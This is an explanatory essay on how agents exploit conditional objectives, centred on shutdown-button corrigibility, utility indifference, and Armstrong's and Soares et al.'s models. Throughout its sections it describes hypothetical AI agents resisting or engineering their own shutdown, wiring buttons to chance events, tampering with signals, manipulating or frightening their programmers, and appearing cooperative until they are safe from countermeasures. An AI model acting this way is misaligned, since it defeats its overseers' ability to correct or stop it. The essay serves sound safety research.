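# How agents exploit conditional objectives by tying their choices to chance events

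## Conditional, causal and counterfactual expectations

A conditional objective requires an agent to maximise an average over only the cases in which a stated event occurs. Such objectives appear in designs for artificial agents that accept shutdown, in schemes that give a reward only if something happens, in evidential decision theory, in arguments that start from the fact of one's own existence, and in machine-learning systems that pick actions based on what usually accompanied success. If a goal makes sense only while a machine is running, for example, it seems natural to score the machine only on the cases where it runs. But an agent with some influence over the event may be able to make it more likely when chance outcomes are good and less likely when they are bad, which raises the agent's score without improving the outcomes themselves.

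Whether this works depends on what the average means. "How well do things go if C?" has three readings, each with its own mathematics, and they can give different answers about the same situation.

### Utility, policies and conditional expectation

A utility function u assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the expected utility of an act as "a probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities". If utility equals the amount of money won, a lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of paying 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 10.

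An agent that acts more than once needs a plan for what to do after each thing it might see. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls such a plan a policy, which is a function from the history of past actions and observations to the next action. "Press the button if the coin lands tails" is part of a policy, and an agent can settle on it before anyone tosses the coin.

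The probability of A given B is the ratio P(A and B) / P(B). The conditional expectation of utility follows the same pattern. Writing w for a complete possible course of events,

E[u | C] = ( Σ P(w) × u(w), over every w in which C holds ) / P(C)

The numerator is the sum of probability-weighted utility over the cases where C holds. Dividing by P(C) rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Cases where C fails don't affect the result, however good or bad they are.

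If P(C) is zero, the ratio is undefined, which causes difficulty for an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate description of a deterministic agent gives probability zero to every act the agent will not take, so the agent cannot compare its options by conditioning on them. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that their agent's model of the world gives every available action a positive probability.

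### One barometer, three answers

The usual example for separating the three readings is a barometer. A fall in air pressure makes the mercury drop and also brings a storm, so the drop and the storm go together although neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes the example from a 1969 work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

To put numbers on it, imagine a farmer who needs rain and assigns utility 10 to a wet day and 0 to a dry one. Pressure is low on half of all mornings. The barometer reads correctly nine times in ten. Rain follows low pressure nine times in ten and high pressure one time in ten, and once the pressure is fixed, the reading has no further bearing on the weather. These assumptions give the following probabilities:

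| | Rain (utility 10) | Dry (utility 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barometer reads low | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Barometer reads high | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Let C be the event that the barometer reads low. If the farmer sees a low reading, which is evidence of favorable weather, the expectation is the ratio above, (0.41 × 10 + 0.09 × 0) / 0.5 = 8.2.

Now suppose the farmer opens the case and pushes the needle to "low". An intervention, written do(C), sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses the same instrument to make the point that moving the needle does nothing to the weather. Formally, one starts from a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from pressure to reading and from pressure to rain, and the joint probability splits into one factor per variable:

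P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(rain | pressure)

Intervening on the reading removes the middle factor, which describes how pressure moves the needle, and leaves the other two unchanged. Pressure no longer determines the needle's position, so the reading gives no evidence about the pressure. The chance of rain is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and E[u | do(C)] is 5.

The third reading is a counterfactual about a particular morning. The barometer read high today, and the question is what the farmer's prospects would have been this same morning had it read low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a three-step procedure for counterfactuals. The first step is to update on what was observed, and here the high reading lowers the probability of low pressure to 0.1. The second is to override the needle's position, setting it to "low". The third is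 to work out the consequences using the updated beliefs about everything upstream of the needle. The chance of rain is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the expected utility is 1.8. If the farmer also knows that the day stayed dry, the expected utility falls to 0, since a different needle position would not have made it rain.

So the same event gives 8.2, 5 or 1.8. The last two differ only in when the evidence is observed, which is after the change for an ordinary intervention and before it for a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who failed to recover. If doctors gave her the drug and she then did not recover, the probability that she recovered is trivially zero. If we know only that she did not recover, the probability that she *would* have recovered with the drug is not trivial to work out. Her failure to recover is then relevant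 evidence because it makes a weak immune system, for instance, more likely.

With no evidence about the particular case, the counterfactual and causal expectations are equal. On half of all mornings the reading is already low, so "had it read low" changes nothing and the counterfactual expectation is 8.2. On the other half it is 1.8. The average is 5, the same as the expectation under the intervention.

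The gap between seeing and doing can also reverse a recommendation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to some disease. Nearly all resistant people also have hypertension, and doctors mostly give a certain drug to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant people and is fatal to everyone else. Among patients who took it, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not, so a naive reader of the records would prescribe it. Yet only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug, against 40% if no one did. The counterfactual result is different again, since the drug would have saved about 2% of the patients who went without it and died. The "hierarchy" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of these three kinds of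 question, from seeing to doing to imagining.

Each step up the ranking needs more information. Conditional expectations need only a table of frequencies. Causal expectations also need a causal graph or an experiment. Counterfactual expectations need the full set of equations by which each variable responds to its causes. Even an experiment is generally not enough for them, because nobody can rerun the same patient's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how uncertain a counterfactual can be without these equations. Suppose 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6% of unexposed people, and these figures give the true causal effect. Ted worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. The probability that he would have stayed healthy without exposure could still be anything from 0.45 to 1, because the percentages do not determine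 how many people would have developed cancer either way. An objective built on counterfactuals therefore needs someone to supply the equations.

### What evidential and causal decision theory maximise

Under evidential decision theory, an agent maximises E[u | a], its expected utility conditional on performing the act a, and so treats the act as evidence. In the formula that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent weighs each hidden state s of the world by P(s | a), so its choice can change its beliefs about facts it cannot affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of days and cannot tell when. On those days she has a 0.9 probability of eating a banana and a 0.9 probability of getting a migraine. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. A banana adds 1 to her utility and a migraine subtracts 20. Migraines follow on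 about 65% of her banana days and 12% of the rest, so her expected utility is about −12 if she eats a banana and about −2.4 if she abstains. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends abstaining, even though the banana would do her no harm. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of choice "managing the news".

An agent who follows causal decision theory maximises E[u | do(a)]. She treats her act as an intervention and weights the hidden states by their unconditional probabilities P(s), on the ground that choosing an act gives no reason to revise beliefs about things the act does not affect. Cheryl's chance of a migraine is then 26% whether or not she eats the banana. Eating it has an expected utility of −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she eats it. The two theories disagree here only if she believes that the deficiency still influences her choice. If she is sure that her deliberation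 has removed that influence, conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same probabilities.

Both theories are about the "if" attached to the agent's own act. A conditional objective contains a second "if", attached to the event C. An agent could reason strictly causally about its act while treating C as evidence.

### The three-step shutdown model

A small model of an agent with an off-switch shows how both can occur in one formula. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) devised it in *Corrigibility* to study whether an agent could be "corrigible", meaning that it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. By default, a capable agent has reason not to cooperate. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent that wants to make paperclips will resist shutdown, even without a separate wish to survive, because it expects fewer paperclips if it is off.

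The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a_1, from a finite set A_1.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, o, from a finite set O. The observations that include a pressed button form a subset called Press. An observation may carry other facts too, such as the result of a coin toss.
3. The agent takes a final action, a_2, from a finite set A_2.

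The programmers supply two utility functions. Normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at stating what they want the agent to achieve if nobody presses the button. It may contain mistakes, which is why there is a button. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards switching off safely once somebody has pressed it. (Assuming that anyone can write down U_S is generous, as Soares and colleagues admit; an agent halfway through constructing a building has no obvious safe way to stop.)

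The probability of observing o after taking a_1 is p(o ; a_1). For any combined utility U, the agent looks ahead to the final action it would choose after each observation, which is A_2(a_1, o), and picks the first action that maximises

E[U ; a_1] = Σ p(o ; a_1) × U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o)), over every o in O

The difficult part is choosing U. Soares and colleagues want an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds other agents only if they also obey the button, and otherwise maximises U_N. The obvious construction uses U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. Suppose the agent can get 10 if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down, and the chance of a press is 0.5. Its expected utility is 6. If it can spend 1 unit of normal utility on persuading the programmers, so that the chance of a press drops to 0.1, it expects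 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, and it will do so. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 reverses the incentive. The agent then expects 15 if it does nothing and 18.9 if it spends 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to 0.9, so it tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving until someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, for costly acts that shift the chance of a press in either direction, some setting of the shutdown reward makes the agent prefer them.

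The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way out called utility indifference. It adds a compensation term to the agent's utility when the button goes down, chosen so that the agent expects the same value whether or not that happens. In the three-step model, Soares and colleagues show, the agent then picks its first action to maximise

E[U_N | O ∉ Press ; a_1]

which is a conditional objective, with C the event that nobody presses the button. The action stands after the semicolon and the event after the bar. One can read the semicolon causally, as do(a_1), and the bar still asks for ordinary conditioning: the sum runs over the cases without a press, divided by their total probability. That probability depends on a_1.

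An agent does not necessarily benefit from being able to influence the event its objective conditions on. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a dog that can touch a barometer and force a high reading. Once it does, the reading no longer gives any information about the pressure, as with the farmer's needle. In the shutdown model, however, the agent's first action can not only force the button up or down but also set up a mechanism that presses it only in some circumstances. This creates a correlation between the button and those circumstances where none existed.

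## How the exploit works

Soares and colleagues arrived at this conditional objective while trying to fix the plain mixture of U_N and U_S. Under that mixture, the agent gains by trying to bring about whichever button position, up or down, gives it more utility.

### From a plain mixture to a compensation term

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a version of this result that refers only to the agent's preferences. Thornley's agent can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. It reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers the prospects it foresees with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers those it foresees with the button pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the theorem's conditions, which include that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices,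 and cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad observes that some natural replies to Thornley drop this last condition. Utility indifference instead aims to remove the preference about the button's state. If the agent expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, the theorem does not imply that it will interfere.

A constant reward for shutting down can equalise the two cases, but the right constant changes with the agent's prospects. In the simplest version of their model, Soares and colleagues remove the incentive to interfere by setting the reward equal to the maximum normal utility the agent could obtain with the button unpressed. If the agent wins a lottery after its makers have fixed the reward, it expects more from running than from shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. *Shutdown Buttons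 and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the opposite case. Whenever a setback lowers the agent's expected normal utility below the fixed reward, the agent presses the button to get the larger reward.

The correction therefore has to follow the agent's prospects. Write a for the agent's first action, and "pressed" for the event that the observation includes a pressed button. The agent receives U_N if the button stays up and U_S + f(a) if it goes down, where the compensation term is

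f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first half is a bonus that compensates the agent, after a press, for the normal utility it would expect with the button up. This removes the agent's reason to prevent a press. The second half is a penalty that takes away whatever the agent expects to get from U_S, which removes its reason to cause a press.

This definition looks circular, because f(a) depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on its utility, which contains f(a). Soares and colleagues point out that the circle is harmless. Once the agent has taken its first action, f(a) is a constant, and adding a constant to every option doesn't change which option is best. After a press the agent simply maximises U_S, so it shuts down as its makers intended. (An agent that acts many times needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history.)

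### Why the agent maximises a conditional expectation

The proof takes three steps. Fix an action a, and let q be the chance of a press after it.

1. If the button stays up, the agent receives U_N. Its expected utility in this case is E[U_N | not pressed; a].
2. If the button goes down, the agent receives U_S + f(a). Its expected utility in this case is E[U_S | pressed; a] + E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]. The two U_S terms cancel and leave E[U_N | not pressed; a] again.
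3. The overall expectation weights the first case by 1 − q and the second by q. Both cases have the same value, so the weights make no difference and E[U; a] = E[U_N | not pressed; a].

For the agent that could get 10 by running and 2 by shutting down, the compensation is 8, so it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Giving up 1 unit to persuade the programmers would lower that to 9 in either case, so the agent leaves them alone. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent won't give up any normal utility, however little, just to change the probability of a press.

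The cancellation in the second step also means that the agent doesn't care how well a shutdown would go. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the shutdown button lowers normal utility by 0.01, and that a shutdown with disobedient machines is a disaster worth −1,000. The agent skips the work because its compensation after a press rises to 1,010, which brings its total back to 10, while making the machines obey would have given it 9.99. Arbital's lesson is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". This matters for the exploit because the agent can count on compensation for any press, including one that it arranged.

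### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues then let the agent's observation include a coin toss. Normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. For its first action, the agent can either watch the coin or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

The compensation formula needs some chance of a press under either action, since otherwise E[U_S | pressed; a] is zero divided by zero. So suppose that the programmers press the button one time in ten for reasons unconnected with the coin. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

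| | Up, heads | Up, tails | Down, heads | Down, tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Build the arm | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If the agent watches, its score is (0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 0) / 0.9 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, which raises its score to (0.45 × 10) / 0.45 = 10, so the agent builds the arm.

The numerator is 4.5 in both calculations, but the arm removes the tails cases from the average, which halves the number the agent divides by. The coin still lands heads half the time, and normal utility averaged over all cases is still 5. The main practical effect is that the chance of a shutdown rises from 10% to 55%.

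Suppose a shutdown is worth 2 under U_S. After a press, an agent that only watches gets compensation of 5 − 2 = 3. An agent that has built the arm gets 10 − 2 = 8, because its expected utility with the button up is 10. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down with a utility of 2 + 8 = 10, the same as if it had won the toss.

Soares and colleagues also describe the agent's behavior in terms of beliefs. Before it observes the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button. If such an agent knows that the arm presses on tails, it can infer that the coin will land heads, so building the arm looks like a way to control the coin. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes an "injured belief system", in which a setback that would lead to a press seems impossible because a press seems impossible.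 Soares and colleagues compare the agent's reasoning with "managing the news", Lewis's complaint about evidential decision theory, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it.

An agent with no interest in changing the probability of a press can still build a machine that makes a press more than five times as likely. Under the theorem, the agent prefers whichever action has the higher value of E[U_N | not pressed; a], which rules out manipulation only when the manipulation lowers that value. Talking the programmers out of a press lowers it, because talking uses up some normal utility and the cases with the button up are otherwise no better than before. The arm raises it, and the agent would give up almost 5 units of normal utility to have the arm. An arm that uses up 4 units, for example, still leaves a score of 6.

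### Lottery tickets and the infinite improbability drive

The agent can at most double its score with a coin. Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, uses a lottery to show how much further the exploit can go. The agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. It then evaluates this plan assuming that the button isn't pressed, and therefore that the ticket wins.

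For example, suppose an agent's utility is 100 if it does nothing, 99 if it buys a lottery ticket and loses, and 1,000,000 if it wins, and the odds of winning are one in ten million. The ticket alone has an expected utility of about 99.1, so an ordinary maximiser doesn't buy it. But if a perfectly reliable device shuts the agent down whenever it loses, the conditional objective counts only the winning outcome, and buying the ticket scores 1,000,000. The agent therefore buys the ticket, and almost certainly loses and shuts itself down.

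Arbital calls such a button an "outcome pump" or "improbability drive". The second name comes from the infinite improbability drive, a spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. If the agent can make sure the button is pressed whenever an unlikely event fails to happen, it acts as if it had a machine for making that event happen.

The agent has to set up the exploit before the draw. A commenter on Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, which presented the original scheme, gives the example of a gamble with a 1% chance of gaining 99 and a 99% chance of losing 1. Its expected value is 0, the same as not playing. If the agent commits to dying whenever it loses, the plan scores 99. But once the agent has lost, if its compensation takes account of the loss, it expects −1 whether it lives or dies, so it has no reason to go through with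 the plan. The commenter therefore has the agent instruct a second agent to play a lottery with a draw at 11 p.m., try to kill the first agent if the ticket loses, and otherwise send it the winnings at 1 a.m. The first agent then stops observing the world so that it can't learn of a loss in time to reconsider. (Armstrong replied that the original scheme blocks this because it ties indifference to a chance event outside the agent's control.) The mechanical arm serves the same purpose as the second agent, since it acts without any further decision by the agent that set it up.

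### Good news, bad news and the programmers

The agent also has an incentive to remove any mechanism that presses the button after *good* news. Suppose somebody has already built the arm and wired it to press on heads. The button then stays up only on tails, so the agent's score is 0. Dismantling the arm raises the score to 5.

Soares and colleagues are more worried about cases in which the mechanism is a person than about an arm on a table, which is fairly harmless to build or dismantle. If the agent learns that its programmers would shut it down after an event that U_N counts as very good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers. This incentive is especially bad because the button exists in case U_N is wrong. A flawed U_N may assign its highest values to the outcomes that would alarm the programmers most, so the agent would be working to disable the button when they most need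 it.

If the agent can't reach the button, it can work through the programmers when events go badly for it too. It can commit to doing something destructive in those cases, so that the programmers press the button. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes the same agent as having an incentive to terrify its user after every setback in order to link setbacks with button presses.

The formula therefore fails two of its requirements, because the agent sometimes has a reason to cause a button press and sometimes to prevent one. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all of their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports a different construction that meets all of them except the one about building new agents, and an extension for that one.

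### The general case

The same exploit works on any conditional objective E[u | C] if the agent can arrange for C to hold only in outcomes whose utility is within some small margin of the best attainable. E[u | C] is then within the same margin of the best attainable utility, because an average can't be lower than its lowest member. The probability of those outcomes doesn't matter as long as it is above zero, so even one in ten million is enough.

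The device's reliability limits the agent's score. Suppose that the lottery agent's device fails to press the button after one losing ticket in a thousand. Failures are about ten thousand times as common as wins, so they make up nearly all the cases in which the button stays up. The score drops from 1,000,000 to about 199. That is still more than the 100 for doing nothing, so the agent buys the ticket even with a poor device. With a failure rate of one in a billion, the score is about 990,000. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to make its own shutdown after a loss as certain as it can.

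A short formula separates the exploit from real improvement. Let 1_C be 1 when C holds and 0 when it does not. The covariance of u and C is E[u × 1_C] − E[u] × P(C), which is positive if C tends to hold where utility is high and zero if the two are unrelated. Rearranging the definition of conditional expectation gives

E[u | C] = E[u] + Cov(u, C) / P(C)

The first term is the average over all cases, which an agent raises by making the world better by its own standards. Coupling C to a chance outcome changes only the second term. For the agent that watches the coin, the average is 5 and the covariance is 0, so the score is 5. For the agent with the arm, the average is still 5, but the covariance is 2.25, and dividing that by 0.45 adds another 5. In the lottery, the covariance is only about 0.1, but P(C) is one in ten million, so dividing by P(C) multiplies the covariance by ten million.

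### What the exploit needs

The second term in the formula depends on division by P(C), the agent's influence over C, and a chance signal that correlates with utility and arrives before C is decided. The coin example shows what happens when any one of these is missing.

| | Score for watching | Score for building the arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 5 | 10 |
| No division by P(C) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
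| A cover over the button stops the arm | 5 | 5 |
| The arm follows an unrelated coin | 5 | 5 |

Without the division, the agent maximises only the numerator. Building the arm leaves the numerator at 4.5, so the agent has no reason to build it, and won't if building it has any downside. But leaving out the division treats every shutdown as worth 0, which is a plain mixture again. The original problem returns, because the agent can raise its score from 4.5 to 5 by disconnecting the button. The choice of zero point also matters now. If tails were worth −10 instead of 0, watching would score 0 and building the arm would score 4.5, because under that objective a shutdown worth 0 is better than a loss of 10.

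How much the agent gains depends on how much it can influence C. If a cover over the button stops the arm completely, the agent scores 5 with or without the arm. If the arm gets through the cover half the time, half of the tails cases stay in the average, and the score is about 6.7. C may also be correlated with the coin without the agent causing it. If the programmers always press the button on tails, the agent's score is already inflated to 10, and it gains nothing by building an arm.

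The signal has to carry information about utility. If the arm follows a second coin unrelated to U_N, the chance of a press still rises to 55%, but the first coin lands heads in half of the remaining cases, as before, so the score stays at 5. If the arm follows the right coin but misreads it one time in five, the score is 8. The exploit also fails if the programmers lock the button before the toss, because the agent then can't make the press depend on the result.

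### Ordinary gambling, and changes in the odds of a press

The lottery agent behaves differently from an agent that loves risk, though the two may look alike. A risk-loving agent might like long odds so much that winning is worth 20,000,000 to it. It would buy a ticket that costs 1 unit, which gives a true expected value of about 101, but not one that costs 5, which lowers the expected value to about 97. Even an extreme risk-lover gives losing its full probability, so a large enough loss will deter it.

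The exploiting agent's losses don't count at all if its device is perfect. If the utility of a losing ticket changes from 99 to −1,000,000, the plan still scores 1,000,000. But if the device fails one time in a thousand, the average includes those losses and the score is far below zero. The exploit also doesn't require the agent to take on any additional risk. In the coin example, somebody tosses the coin whatever the agent does, and the arm only determines which results the agent counts.

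The exploit also differs from making C more or less likely. Arbital illustrates the difference with an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose that under U_N a miss is worth 100 and a hit is worth 0, while under U_S a shutdown is worth 50 whether or not the asteroid hits. An agent with the plain mixture expects 1 from running and 50 from shutting down. It correctly judges that shutdown offers more, so it acts to make a button press more likely.

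Arbital then considers an agent that gives the case with the button up a fixed weight of 0.75 and the case with the button down 0.25, whatever their real probabilities. This agent gains nothing by changing only the chance of a press. If the button is unrelated to the asteroid, the agent's score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 50 = 13.25, however often somebody presses the button. But the agent still uses a conditional expectation within each case, which means dividing by the probability of that case. If it commits to pressing the button exactly when the asteroid hits, the asteroid misses whenever the button is up, and the score becomes 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 87.5. As Arbital puts it, the agent acts as if it could reduce the chance of a strike to 25%, or give a lottery ticket a 75% chance of winning. Under the 2015 compensation formula, which in effect gives the case with the button up a weight of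 1, the agent acts as if it could prevent the strike with certainty.

Coupling can raise the agent's score without changing the probability of C. Suppose a random device presses the shutdown button half the time, regardless of the coin, so the agent scores 5. The agent then rewires the device to press the button exactly when the coin lands tails. The agent now scores 10, but the chance of a press is still one half, so counting shutdowns would not reveal the change.

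## Conditioning on a chance event the agent cannot influence

The coin and lottery exploits work because the agent decides when the shutdown button is pressed. Armstrong's original 2010 version of utility indifference ties the compensation to a random shutdown-mechanism fault that the agent can't influence. The agent plans as if the fault will occur, although it almost never does.

### Armstrong's 2010 scheme

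Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI with motives that its makers don't fully understand, and a person ready to blow up the AI if it turns hostile. The AI has a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person first. To remove this reason, Armstrong puts a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, between the detonator and the explosives. When the person triggers the detonator, the explosives go off if X = 1, which has probability p close to 1, and fail if X = 0.

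Armstrong then changes the AI's utility u, but only in worlds where X = 1. Take all the worlds that share one history up to the measurement. Call the ones with an explosion E_1 and the ones with a failed detonator E_0. In E_1 the new utility is

v = u − E[u | E_1] + E[u | E_0]

and everywhere else it is still u. The average of v over E_1 is E[u | E_0], the same as its average over E_0, so the AI doesn't care which way the measurement goes or how large p is. It values being blown up exactly as much as it would have valued a failed detonator in the same situation.

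*AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives a numerical example. An AI that rebels fails 1% of the time if it ignores the observer, and 2% of the time if it also tries to take control of the observer, because more can go wrong in the longer plan. Under v, the risk of an explosion gives the AI no reason to choose the longer plan, so it ignores the observer, who can then blow it up with probability p.

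A commenter on the post doubted that this would help much. The AI acts as if the explosives will fail, but the observer could still call somebody at the power plant, so the AI has as much reason as before to avoid causing alarm. It would look cooperative until it could survive everything else people might try. Armstrong conceded that the explosives weren't an ideal example, and suggested that the AI might at least deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

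Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to an event that is merely unknown, for two reasons. The probability p has to stay the same as the AI learns more. And if the AI could work out beforehand that the detonator was certain to work, E_0 would have probability zero and its average would be zero divided by zero. (A coin toss in a chaotic environment might also do.)

### The distribution the agent acts on

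The same idea carries over to the shutdown button. Suppose that pressing the button sends a signal down a wire, and that the signal has a small probability ε of failing. The failure is an exogenous event, meaning that the agent can neither influence it nor correlate it with anything else. If someone presses the button and the signal works, the agent receives U_S plus the compensation term

g(a) = E[U_N | pressed, fails; a] − E[U_S | pressed, works; a]

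In every other case the agent receives U_N. The bonus here comes from cases where somebody presses the button and the signal fails, whereas in the 2015 formula from Soares and colleagues it comes from cases where nobody presses the button.

The U_S terms cancel, as they did under the 2015 formula. After a press, the agent therefore expects E[U_N | pressed, fails; a] whether or not the signal works, and its overall expectation is

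E[U; a] = P(not pressed; a) × E[U_N | not pressed; a] + P(pressed; a) × E[U_N | pressed, fails; a]

This is the expected normal utility under a distorted probability distribution. The distortion sets the probability of "pressed and works" to zero and scales up the probability of "pressed and fails" to make up the difference. Cases without a press keep their true probabilities.

Take the agent that builds an arm to press the button on tails, with programmers who also press it one time in ten for unrelated reasons. If the signal fails 1% of the time, the two distributions are:

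| After building the arm | True probability | Probability the agent acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not pressed, heads | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Not pressed, tails | 0 | 0 |
| Pressed, works, heads | 0.0495 | 0 |
| Pressed, works, tails | 0.495 | 0 |
| Pressed, fails, heads | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Pressed, fails, tails | 0.005 | 0.50 |

Heads has a total probability of 0.5 in both columns. Normal utility is 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so the arm scores 5. Watching the coin also scores 5, so the agent has no reason to build anything.

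The coin keeps its true odds because the signal failure is independent of it. Heads and tails occur in the same proportion among presses with a failed signal as among all presses, so rescaling the probability of those cases doesn't favor either side. If the lottery agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses the button after a loss, the losses now count, because the agent imagines itself still running with a losing ticket. This plan scores about 99.1, less than the 100 for doing nothing.

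This also explains Armstrong's answer to the commenter who proposed having a second agent kill the first after a lost lottery. The 2010 scheme compensates the agent only for a death caused by the detonator. By the time anyone activates the detonator, the agent has lost the lottery in both E_1 and E_0, so its compensation for the explosion is the value of surviving after losing the lottery.

The agent's objective is still conditional. If nobody presses the button, a fault in the wire makes no difference, so the objective reduces to E[U_N | the signal would fail; a], which still involves dividing by a tiny probability. But the agent cannot tie the condition to a lottery. No arrow in the causal graph leads into the fault, so conditioning on the fault is equivalent to intervening to cause it.

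### If the agent can tamper with the wire

Conditioning on the fault works only if the agent cannot influence it. Suppose the lottery agent can reach the wire. It makes sure that somebody presses the button, and installs a device that cuts the wire if its ticket wins. If the signal otherwise always works, "pressed and fails" happens only when the ticket wins, so the agent acts as if it is certain to win.

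Natural faults leave some losing tickets in the average and so lower the score, as an unreliable device did in the original lottery. The makers want these faults to be as rare as possible so that the button works, but the rarer natural faults are, the more an agent gains by causing a few of its own.

The tampering can also be very slight. In the coin example, suppose that the signal fails 1% of the time, that somebody is sure to press the button, and that the agent can raise the failure rate to 2% when the coin lands heads. If it does, two thirds of all failures happen when the coin lands heads, so the agent's score rises from 5 to about 6.7. The button's true reliability falls only from 99% to 98.5%.

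Armstrong thought that an agent would need "superscience" to change the odds of a quantum event. That seems right for the measurement itself, but its result has to reach the explosives or the off-switch through ordinary equipment. From outside, a fault in that equipment would look much like a measurement that didn't trigger the shutdown. The condition must therefore refer to the measurement's result, not to whether the shutdown happened.

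### A sub-agent that acts while the agent sleeps

Another example separates the two compensation rules without a lottery. An AI that wants paperclips builds a sub-agent and then goes into stasis, so it doesn't observe what follows. The sub-agent receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, each amount equally likely, and can turn each unit into one paperclip. It can also press a button that changes the AI's goal from paperclips to staples. The sub-agent can always make 42 staples without using the resources.

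If the sub-agent never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average. Now suppose the AI builds a sub-agent that presses the button when it receives 5 units or fewer. It then makes 42 staples if the change of goal goes through, and paperclips if it doesn't.

Under plain compensation, the AI gets credit after a press for the paperclips it would expect without one. The sub-agent leaves the button alone only when it has 6 to 10 units, which average 8. After a press, the AI's utility is therefore 42 + 8 − 42 = 8, and the policy scores

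½ × 8 + ½ × (42 + 8 − 42) = 8

The AI prefers this to the honest 5.5, although the sub-agent receives no more resources than before. The policy only moves the poor draws into cases the AI doesn't count.

With a failure event, the AI gets credit after a press for the paperclips it would expect if somebody pressed the button and the change of goal failed. The button goes down only when there are 1 to 5 units, which average 3. The score is

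½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5

which is what the AI gets by never pressing.

Stasis stops the AI from learning how many units there are. An AI that stayed awake could receive separate compensation for each amount, so a press with 2 units would be worth 2 and sorting the draws would gain nothing, even under the plain rule. Once the AI is asleep, the plain rule can only use an average, and the sub-agent controls which draws go into it. Conditioning on the failure event doesn't require knowing the number of units. Armstrong's 2010 report proves that the adjustment still balances if the AI lumps together histories it can't tell apart, because X is independent of all of them and splits each one in the same ratio.

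### Betting that the signal will fail

The scheme's drawback is that the agent acts on a badly wrong probability for one event. In the wire example, the signal almost always works, but whenever the agent considers a press, it plans as if the signal is sure to fail, and anyone who knows this can take advantage of it.

Suppose the signal fails one time in a thousand, and the agent has assets worth 100 units of normal utility. The agent offers a businessperson a deal in which it makes sure that somebody presses its button. If the signal works, the agent hands over everything it owns, and if the signal fails, the businessperson pays it 1,000. The businessperson expects to gain 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9 and accepts. The agent values the deal at a gain of 1,000, even though it will almost certainly be shut down and lose all its assets.

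The agent would stake everything it has on the signal failing, even for a tiny prize, no matter how small the chance of failure, even one in 10^100. The compensation term cancels the agent's losses when the signal works, including any loss in U_S, so the people who would have inherited the assets bear the loss.

The bet also gives the agent an incentive to cause a press, and the scheme is meant to prevent such incentives. Armstrong acknowledged in the 2010 discussion that conditional offers can break indifference. A reward promised for X = 0 raises the agent's utility even when X = 1, while a reward promised for X = 1 has no effect on it. An outsider could therefore induce the agent to get itself shut down by promising a payment that the outsider will almost never have to make.

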